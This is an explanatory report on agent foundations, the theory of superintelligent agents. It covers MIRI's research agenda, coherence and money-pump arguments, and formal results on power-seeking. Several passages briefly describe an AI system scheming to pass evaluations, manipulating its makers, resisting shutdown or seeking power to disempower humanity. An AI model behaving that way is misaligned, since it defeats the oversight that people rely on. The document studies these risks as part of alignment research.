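# Theoretical foundations for reasoning about superintelligent agents before they exist

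## What it means to reason about agents that do not yet exist

Theorists who study superintelligent agents try to work out, mostly through definitions and proofs, how an AI system far more capable than people would learn, make decisions and respond to correction. They can't run experiments on such a system because nobody has built one. Much of their research is called agent foundations, the study of the concepts and mathematics of idealised agents. Most agent foundations researchers care about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. They disagree with other alignment researchers about how necessary their work is. According to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index page on the forum where much of the research appears, some think alignment requires clearing up basic confusions about agents, while others prefer more conventional approaches.

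### Agents, goals and probabilities

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in a way we can usefully describe as pursuing goals. Its environment is whatever it observes and acts on. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action after each possible history of observations. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to hypotheses before it sees evidence. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

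Suppose a delivery robot can take a long road or a short one. The long road always gets the parcel there late, which has a utility of 7. The short road gets it there on time, with a utility of 10, unless snow has blocked the road, in which case the parcel never arrives and the utility is 0. The robot's prior gives an 80% chance that the short road is open. The expected utility of the short road is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so the robot takes it.

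Now suppose the robot hears a traffic report before it leaves. The report includes a warning 90% of the time when snow has blocked the short road, and 10% of the time when it has not. After a warning, the probability that the short road is open drops from 80% to about 31% (0.08 divided by 0.26). Its expected utility is then about 3.1, so the long road, worth 7, is better. The policy "take the short road unless there is a warning" has an expected utility of 0.72 × 10 + 0.26 × 7 = 9.02, compared with 8 for always taking the short road.

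An observer who knew the robot's utilities and probabilities could predict its choice exactly by doing the same calculation. This method fails when the agent can do calculations the observer can't, and a superintelligence would be the extreme case.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much capability they require. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, requires more than this, since the system must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence should reliably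 do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with newer tools they might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. This report also uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in practically every field. That excludes AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins.

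No AI system of late 2026 meets this standard. Some have proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove, such as finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But Genewein and colleagues still find clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't invent the thoughts of a character much smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein call the general observation the Vingean principle, a name they credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

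Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than its programmers. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that they therefore could not foresee all its moves, since anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to prediction "without machine aid", because someone with a copy of the program can run it to find its next move. Nobody can do this with a superintelligence that has not been built.

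The principle also fails in very simple, closed domains. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can play it better than that.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would steer towards positions it rated highly, and they could be fairly confident that it would beat most opponents. A thought experiment from LessWrong compares Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In a position with twenty legal moves, an observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play can give each move a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same odds. The observer's expectations about the next move are identical for the two players, yet the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The observer can consistently hold both expectations only because they lack the computing power to trace every line of play to its end. A strange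 move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

The forecast is based on the claim that Deep Blue always makes the move its search rates highest. Theories of superintelligent agents are meant to provide claims of this form, which describe what any agent of a certain design would do without listing its actions.

Chess is an easy case because the rules are fixed, everyone agrees on who has won, and the programmers wrote the goal themselves. Genewein and colleagues expect the final goals of AI systems to become hard to predict as the systems move well past human ability. A partial answer, also from LessWrong, is that one can sometimes recognise good means without knowing the end. People who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.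 The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would seek similar means such as resources and survival, needs a separate argument.

### From below and from above

Genewein and colleagues distinguish between reducing uncertainty about superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from today's systems, and from above, by studying a theoretical limit that no system can exceed.

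Scaling laws, which extrapolate from curves fitted to the performance of smaller models, have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family very accurately, though they have failed in some other settings. The inputs to scaling also seem to be growing fairly steadily. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, which would amount to a factor of ten billion if it continued for ten more years.

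Extrapolating from existing systems is risky because a superintelligence may be very different from anything on the trend curve. Nobody knows how much more capable ten billion times more compute would make a system, and small errors in an estimated growth rate compound quickly. Most benchmarks also compare systems with people, so they stop distinguishing between systems at about the level where superintelligence would begin.

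AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, sets an upper limit for any superintelligence that anyone could build. It plans over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and no agent can earn more reward on average under that weighting. Results from computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, set other upper limits.

A bound can be true and nearly useless, as Genewein and colleagues illustrate by returning to chess. Provably perfect play requires a search through a game tree too large even for very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. That doesn't mean anyone could beat it, because heuristics give very strong play with a tiny fraction of the computation. For a limit to matter in practice, the problem would have to be hard to solve even approximately, and theorists know much less about that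 kind of hardness. For many problems, the only way to learn how good the fast approximations are may be to find them and run them.

The ideal agent might also bear little resemblance to what engineers build. AIXI Labs, a research group founded in July 2026 to apply the theory of AIXI to safety, believes that agents trained by reward over long horizons come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. Its founders say that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. A reader who replied to their announcement granted that one can define a sequence of agents that converges on something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a sequence. The objection is serious because predictions about behaviour carry over to trained agents only if the resemblance is real, although a ceiling on performance holds for every agent, however people train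 it.

Genewein and colleagues recommend putting measurement first when studying capabilities and using theory to complement it. This is sensible for judging what a superintelligence could do. But benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of what it would choose to do, and most of the theory in agent foundations is about choice.

### The fields and their questions

The delivery robot's problem came with two actions, a short list of outcomes and known odds. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent in the real world starts with none of these. Someone has to define which possible worlds it considers, which actions count as available to it, and what "would happen" if it took an action that it will not in fact take. Each of these three problems has its own field of research.

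| Field | What it should answer about a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Agency | When does it make sense to describe the system as pursuing goals, and what follows about its behaviour? |
| Idealised learning | What would an agent with unlimited computation come to believe and do, and how near could a real one get? |
| Embedded agents | How can an agent learn and plan when it is a physical part of the world it models? |
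| Decision theory | Which action is best when others can predict the agent's choice, or run the same program? |
| Reasoning with limited computation | How sure should the agent be of facts it has had no time to work out, and when can it trust a successor smarter than itself? |
| Control | Can designers make it accept correction or shutdown without resisting, or manipulating the people who decide? |
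| Theory of training | Which goals and habits does training put into a neural network, and do they last in unfamiliar situations? |

These fields depend on one another. An agent inside the world it models is smaller than that world and cannot compute everything that follows from its own beliefs, so Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of embedded agents needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not had time to compute. They think any satisfactory account of what would happen if an agent acted differently needs such a theory too. The question about successors applies the Vingean principle to AI systems themselves. An AI system that designs a smarter one has to approve the design without knowing what its successor will do, just as human engineers would.

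Unlike the others, the last row concerns the networks that companies now train rather than an ideal. *Learning Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a failure of learning. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere, such as when its inputs change or when the reward was a poor stand-in for what its makers wanted. The institute also wants work on groups of agents, and its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda covers which incentives would lead strategic AI agents to outcomes that people want.

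### Who has done the work

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released the field's first widely known research programme, an agenda by Soares and Fallenstein arguing that some theory must be developed before the system is built. Six supporting papers covered topics from corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resistance or manipulation) to how an agent could learn human values. The agenda was originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the institute added "agent foundations" to the title in 2016, partly to distinguish the work from a second agenda on machine learning. In November 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published the full text of "Embedded Agency", which organised many of the open problems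 around the fact that a real agent is part of its world. LessWrong still bases most of its list of the field's questions on that essay. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and the work now continues in many smaller places.

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, organises many of the field's meetings and much of its training. It planned a March 2026 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University for about 35 people, and a broader one in Berkeley in August for 150 to 200. The peer-reviewed Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and is open for submissions. Its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of idealised agents, and Andrew Saxe, who studies how neural networks learn. Some groups are very small; AIXI Labs, which advertised a job in 2026, had a core team of three, including Hutter. Mainstream mathematicians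 have also taken up related questions. In September the American Institute of Mathematics scheduled a workshop on mathematical foundations for AI agents, whose topics include robustness and control theory.

The largest recent sum came from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict. The fund covers all of alignment, so only part of its £27 million goes to theory of the kind in the table. The institute promised another round for summer 2026. Its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme that year is unlikely, though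 the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

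## The argument that theory must come before the system

MIRI's 2014 agenda asked researchers to develop theory before anyone builds a superintelligence. Engineers often work in the opposite order, so Soares and Fallenstein had to explain why this case is different. They give their reasons in several parts of the agenda. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Tests can't show how a system smarter than its makers will behave in every situation outside the tests, and a mistake by such a system could be catastrophic.
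2. To be justifiably confident in the system, people need a precise statement of the problem it is meant to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system solves it.
3. The explanation has to wait until there is a system to explain, but people can work on the statement now.
4. Ordinary AI research may not produce the statement, because methods that nobody understands well may be enough to build a superintelligence.
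5. People can't safely leave the job to the superintelligent systems themselves.

If all of this is right, people should work out the statement themselves, before the system exists.

### Behaviour outside the tests

The agenda's main example of unexpected behaviour comes from a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm repeatedly varied candidate designs and kept the ones that scored best. It found a design that used the tracks of a printed circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

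So a search can exploit any part of the physical world that affects its score, including parts its designers left out of their model. Even a genetic algorithm with no intelligence and no built-in knowledge of radio can do this. But the experiment is poor evidence that testing fails, because people discovered the radio by running the search on real hardware and examining the result. It comes closest to illustrating the agenda's concern in that the circuit passed its test but would presumably have stopped working in a room with no other computers.

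Engineers could also test in stages, building systems only slightly smarter than people, putting strong safeguards around them and learning from what they do. But nobody knows whether those lessons would carry over to much smarter systems. A system might also recognise that it is being tested. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that passing a safety evaluation is weaker evidence of safety if future systems could "scheme", which means behaving well during the evaluation in order to pass and then acting dangerously after release.

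This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a weaker reason to study agent foundations, because other research also looks for evidence that tests can't provide. Interpretability researchers try to read a network's computations directly. Guaranteed Safe AI, another approach in the 2024 review, aims to specify safe outcomes rigorously and prove mathematically which systems achieve them. Still, both may need some of the theory that agent foundations tries to develop. A proof of safety requires a precise definition of what is safe, and someone who searches a network for its goals has to know what would count as a goal.

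### Definitions that hold under pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth gives another argument that precise definitions are needed. He starts with a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad, and engineers train an AI system to bring about the good ones. This can go wrong in two ways, and in both the results look fine at first. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system learns to make things look good. Even if the labels are perfect, the system may learn a goal that matches them only in situations like those in training. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use condoms.

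The problems become severe when a capable system pursues the wrong target very hard. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, then made nails more like lumps of steel when they switched to total weight. Goodhart's law is the general rule that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it.

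Wentworth thinks the right definition can avoid this. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but a clever adversary could still learn something from more complicated statistics. If they make sure the mutual information between the two is zero, the adversary can learn nothing from the radio signal.

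A leak can be uncorrelated with a signal and still reveal information about it. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks L = X². The covariance of X and L is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0, so they are uncorrelated. But anyone who receives L = 0 knows that X = 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and here it is about 0.92 bits. Mutual information is zero only if P(X | L) = P(X) for every possible L. In that case, listening to the radio leaves the adversary as uncertain about X as before, however good their analysis is.

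Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name". He thinks alignment researchers need True Names for concepts such as goals, optimisation and abstraction. But a definition can hold under any amount of optimisation pressure and still leave out an important channel. The guarantee in his example covers only the radio, and the same device might leak information through its power supply, just as the evolved oscillator depended on signals from outside the circuit.

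Wentworth also concedes that people sometimes find methods that work before they have the theory. The one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is never reused, was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Markets and reputations mostly solved the problem of bad nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of them. His answer is that people also got encryption and markets wrong many times, often with disastrous results, and that without a True Name they might discover too late that an alignment method had failed. This is a strong argument that theory would make success likelier and easier to recognise, but it doesn't show that success without theory is impossible.

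### Poe, Shannon and chess

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain how it helps to state a problem precisely. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last. But he concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own move did, its opponent's would not.

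In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that gets around Poe's objection. It uses a tree that contains every legal move and every reply, to the end of every possible game. Each final position has a value V of 1 if the machine has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if it has lost. Each earlier position gets its V from the positions one move later, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. V is the highest of those later values if it is the machine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The machine always moves to the position with the highest V. It doesn't need to know what the opponent will do, because the tree covers every reply.

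No computer can build the whole tree of possible chess games. Practical programs search part of it and estimate the rest, but the full tree makes clear what they are estimating. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be quite hard to justify confidence in these shortcuts without the idea of the full tree. They want a similar foundation for general intelligence.

The chess example shows that an intelligent person can be badly wrong about what machines can do because a concept is missing, and that an algorithm nobody can run may supply the concept. But confidence doesn't always require theory. People played excellent chess for centuries before Shannon, and a master's record of wins was a good reason to trust the master's next move. A record like that is enough when future games resemble past ones. The example therefore supports the agenda's conclusion only if a superintelligence will face situations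 that differ from its tests in ways that matter.

Shannon's tree was also a theory of how to play chess well, which is useful to anyone building a chess program. Soares and Fallenstein accept that their own research might likewise make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, but they think it would help much more with designing aligned ones.

### Rockets without Newton

The agenda's critics often asked what these abstract problems had to do with real AI systems. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", posted on LessWrong in October 2018. It is set in a world where people have learned to build aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at an institute concerned with getting a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso thinks the pilot should point the nose at the Moon and steer along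 the way. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so a way of correcting course that works near the ground could fail when the pilot needs it.

Beth's institute studies a much simpler problem. If the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air, how fast would a cannon have to fire a ball for it to circle the planet forever? Newton's laws give the answer in one line. Gravity has to supply the acceleration that keeps the ball moving in a circle, so v²/R = g, where v is the ball's speed, R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who really knew how to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

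*Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, an earlier essay version of the analogy, addresses the common question of what would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus. Critics imagined a pilot who couldn't add up small course corrections fast enough. Theorists usually have a more general problem in mind. They expect that people who lack the basic concepts won't be able to make a sound plan.

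The dialogue is a good explanation of why someone worried about real systems might study unrealistic ones, but it is weak evidence about AI. Readers already know that Newton's laws exist, are simple and apply to both cannonballs and rockets. Nobody knows whether intelligence has laws like these. The dialogue also leaves out the danger of failure, so Alfonso could reasonably suggest launching some rockets and learning from the ones that miss. To rule that out, Beth would need a separate argument that the first miss could leave no chance to try again.

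### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the belief that a simple theory can capture intelligence. He thought this mindset was common in the rationalist community, the circle of writers and readers around LessWrong, and he linked his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about this mindset. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, people with this mindset see intelligence as more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no simple formula derives an organism's fitness from more basic traits. Calculating it would require describing almost everything about the organism and its environment.

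Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks. If they don't all approximate something simple, intelligence may have no equivalent of Shannon's tree. Human reasoning works in many areas that evolution never prepared it for, which could suggest a simple underlying principle. Ngo answered that animals can also do well in new environments, and this doesn't make fitness simple.

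Supporters of the research have a reply that doesn't depend on settling this. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) explains that one of the main arguments for the work requires only that researchers become much less confused about agents, even if the resulting theory is imprecise or there is no final theory at all. In biology, for example, nobody can calculate the exact fitness of a bacterium, but biologists can still predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will favour resistant strains. A similarly imprecise theory of agents could warn people about general tendencies, but it could not guarantee that a particular system was safe.

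Ngo now holds something close to the view he once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he thinks agents of every size follow the same "scale-free" principles, which would let technical alignment researchers learn from social sciences such as politics and economics. This gives the 2014 agenda only limited support, since that agenda looked mainly to logic, probability and decision theory. Rice's wiki notes that the two sides don't even agree on what the dispute is about, and no result so far has settled it.

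### Steam engines and exploding boilers

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many machines worked before anyone could explain them, but argue that theory should come first when mistakes can kill people. Steam power is a good test of their view because it was both useful and deadly. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1992) told its history as a warning to software engineers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted her paper.

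James Watt kept the steam in his engines at low pressure because he thought high pressure would cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other inventors built high-pressure engines. Engineers soon learned a lot about how steam behaved in the cylinder, but very little about what happened in the boiler, which was the part that exploded. They added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The engineers did not understand the boilers, and poorly trained operators had an incentive to override the safety devices to get more work out of the engine. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

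The history of steam boilers supports the agenda's claims that ordinary research can make a machine powerful while the science of its safety lags, and that safety measures often fail when nobody understands the danger. But it does not show that a complete theory must come first. The accidents themselves advanced the science. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied explosions for six years, and its reports corrected popular errors about steam and gave guidelines for building safer boilers. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents, although scientists did not understand the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century. Enforcement also mattered. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States.

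People could learn from exploding boilers because each explosion left most of society unharmed. The agenda assumes that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. If failures of advanced AI turn out to be limited and easy to notice, the history of the steam engine supports building carefully and learning along the way. But if one failure could be permanent, that history is alarming, because the learning took decades of deaths.

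Another objection is that safety and capability have to develop together, because even a primitive working system helps greatly in thinking about safety. The agenda had a good answer in 2014, when there were no generally capable systems to study and waiting for them seemed reckless. That answer is weaker now that researchers can experiment on AI agents that write software and prove theorems. These agents may still differ from a superintelligence in the ways that matter most, but theorists now have much less reason to work without experiments. Leveson wanted both theory and experiments for software. She argued that mathematics alone could not show whether a method made programs safer, because the people using it make mistakes.

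### Handing over the job

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to do much of the later research on AI, and they tried to identify the part that people could not safely delegate. The agenda's first version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, had a section called "Research that Cannot be Delegated". Computer vision is fairly safe to delegate, because an automated engineer with poor eyesight could still make good contributions, and almost any goal would give it a reason to see better. But a system that already has a reason to manipulate its makers can't be trusted to work out how to keep AI systems from manipulating people.

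They also argue that people have to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI system for faster approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning and check the results against the ideal. Without that knowledge, a person could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble judging the answer.

This isn't enough to establish the premise. A system could be far better than people at mathematics without having any reason to deceive them, and people can check its proofs with software instead of trusting the system. They would still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they meant, but that is a much smaller task than the whole research programme. The agenda allows people to delegate work to early smarter-than-human systems if they can trust the research enough. How far they can trust it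 is an empirical question that nobody could have studied in 2014.

### Necessary or only helpful

The agenda is ambiguous about whether theory must come first or would only help. Its introduction says the research will make it "easier" to develop aligned systems. Later, the agenda calls it "crucial that certain theoretical insights come first", and says people are unlikely to be able to align a superintelligence made from poorly understood heuristics. Rice and Manheim found the same ambiguity among the research's supporters more generally, and distinguished four versions of the case for it.

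| Version | What the research has to provide | Is alignment hopeless without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | Makes no such claim |
| Deconfusion | Much clearer concepts, though not necessarily a precise theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will act | Yes |

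Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict well enough how at least one advanced AI system will act, which they could then choose to build. Prediction requires a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, including those whose makers don't understand them, which is much harder. But a theory that meets only the easier standard is useful only if companies are willing to build the system it describes, and today they train neural networks instead.

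The weak claim, that theory helps, survives all the objections. Rice and Manheim give the example of Wei Dai, who argues that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail, but doesn't say that it matters more than other safety research. Because the claim is so limited, it is easy to defend, but a funder or a young mathematician can't use it to decide what to put first.

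The strong claim, that alignment will fail without theory, has much less support. It requires that people can't recover from early failures, that no other method can provide enough confidence, and that the missing theory exists in a form people can find. The analogies with chess, rockets and steam don't establish any of these. Some researchers still hold this view, as in Mikhail Samin's 2022 LessWrong post "You won't solve alignment without agent foundations".

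MIRI's retreat from the field also leaves open whether theory must come first. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results in time. Someone can doubt that the theory will be ready in time and still think it is necessary, and anyone who believes both has a strong reason to want to delay building superintelligence.

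## Agency and what follows from having goals

Wentworth wants precise definitions of concepts such as goals, and researchers still disagree about which systems have goals. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by the independent researcher Alex Altair, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that does "something like maximizing a utility function", has something like a model of the world, and has a boundary with inputs and outputs.

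Altair wants a sharper definition that can handle awkward cases, such as a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, and biological evolution. Each of these pushes a system towards a small set of its possible states, yet few people would call the ball an agent. He also lists as an open problem how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent by examining it. Solving this would help with safety evaluations.

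An older line of work studies only a system's choices, not its internal workings. If the choices are consistent in certain ways, an observer can describe them with a utility function.

### Four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when this is possible. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, such as an 80% chance that a parcel arrives on time and a 20% chance that it never arrives. There are four axioms:

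- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

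An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when the expected value of u is higher for X.

The theorem also gives the delivery robot's utilities a meaning. They were 10 for a parcel that arrives on time, 7 for late and 0 for never. The 10 and 0 are arbitrary, like the numbers assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale. But once they are fixed, the 7 means that the robot is indifferent between a parcel that certainly arrives late and a lottery with a 70% chance that it arrives on time and a 30% chance that it never arrives.

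The robot doesn't have to calculate utilities for this to be true. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a real agent to satisfy the axioms.

### The money pump

The usual reason is that agents that violate the axioms can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and $100, and it will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each time and ends up with A and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has A and $1.

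In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter standard. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. Otherwise the loss might show only that the agent was badly informed.

Many writers on AI safety extended this reasoning to superintelligence, in what is called a coherence argument. They argued that any agent which can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. A sufficiently advanced AI system would not do that, they reasoned, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007. Yudkowsky later described the relevant theorems as "multiple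 spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

The argument was attractive because it seemed to predict something about every superintelligence, no matter who built it or how. An agent able to improve itself would also have a reason to remove habits that waste its resources.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the argument's first claim. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and some of the other cited results concern only an agent's beliefs. The closest is the complete class theorem, under which a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But this theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

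Thornley thinks completeness is doubtful. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what he calls a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

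A trader can't pump money from this person if they never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they turned down earlier. Suppose they start with the egg and a dollar and swap these for the album, since they have no preference between the two. If they then swapped the album for the egg alone, they would have lost a dollar. Their preferences don't require them to make both swaps, and the rule rules out the second, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. They would keep the album.

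Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work out what it would do later. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

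Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found the definition odd. He offered a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps that ends where it began costs it money overall, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley replied that avoiding circular preferences falls far short of maximising expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his set-up already assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. He thinks the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals at all, and that there are plausible arguments for this.

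Thornley is right about the theorems, but it is less clear how much allowing gaps in an agent's preferences changes the forecast. An agent with one or two gaps would be hard to tell apart from an expected-utility maximiser, while an agent with many could behave very differently. Money-pump arguments don't establish which kind people are likely to build. They still support the modest prediction that a capable agent probably won't have cyclic preferences in situations where someone could exploit them.

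Even if every superintelligence did maximise expected utility, we could predict very little from that alone. A robot that only spins on the spot maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it spins at every moment and 0 to all others. Forecasting what an agent will do also requires an assumption about what its utility function depends on.

### Similar means for different ends

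The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to rest on only weak assumptions of this kind. Omohundro made an early case for it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, arguing that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

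Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents won't necessarily seek power just because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The usual argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

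*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the thesis. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy maximizes reward over time, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

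Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single final state, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to a junction, where it can choose among three other final states. We don't know the reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the final state, so the agent heads for the best of the four. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4. If γ is close to 0, the agent only compares the single final state with the junction itself, and the probability drops to 1/2.

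Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single final state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

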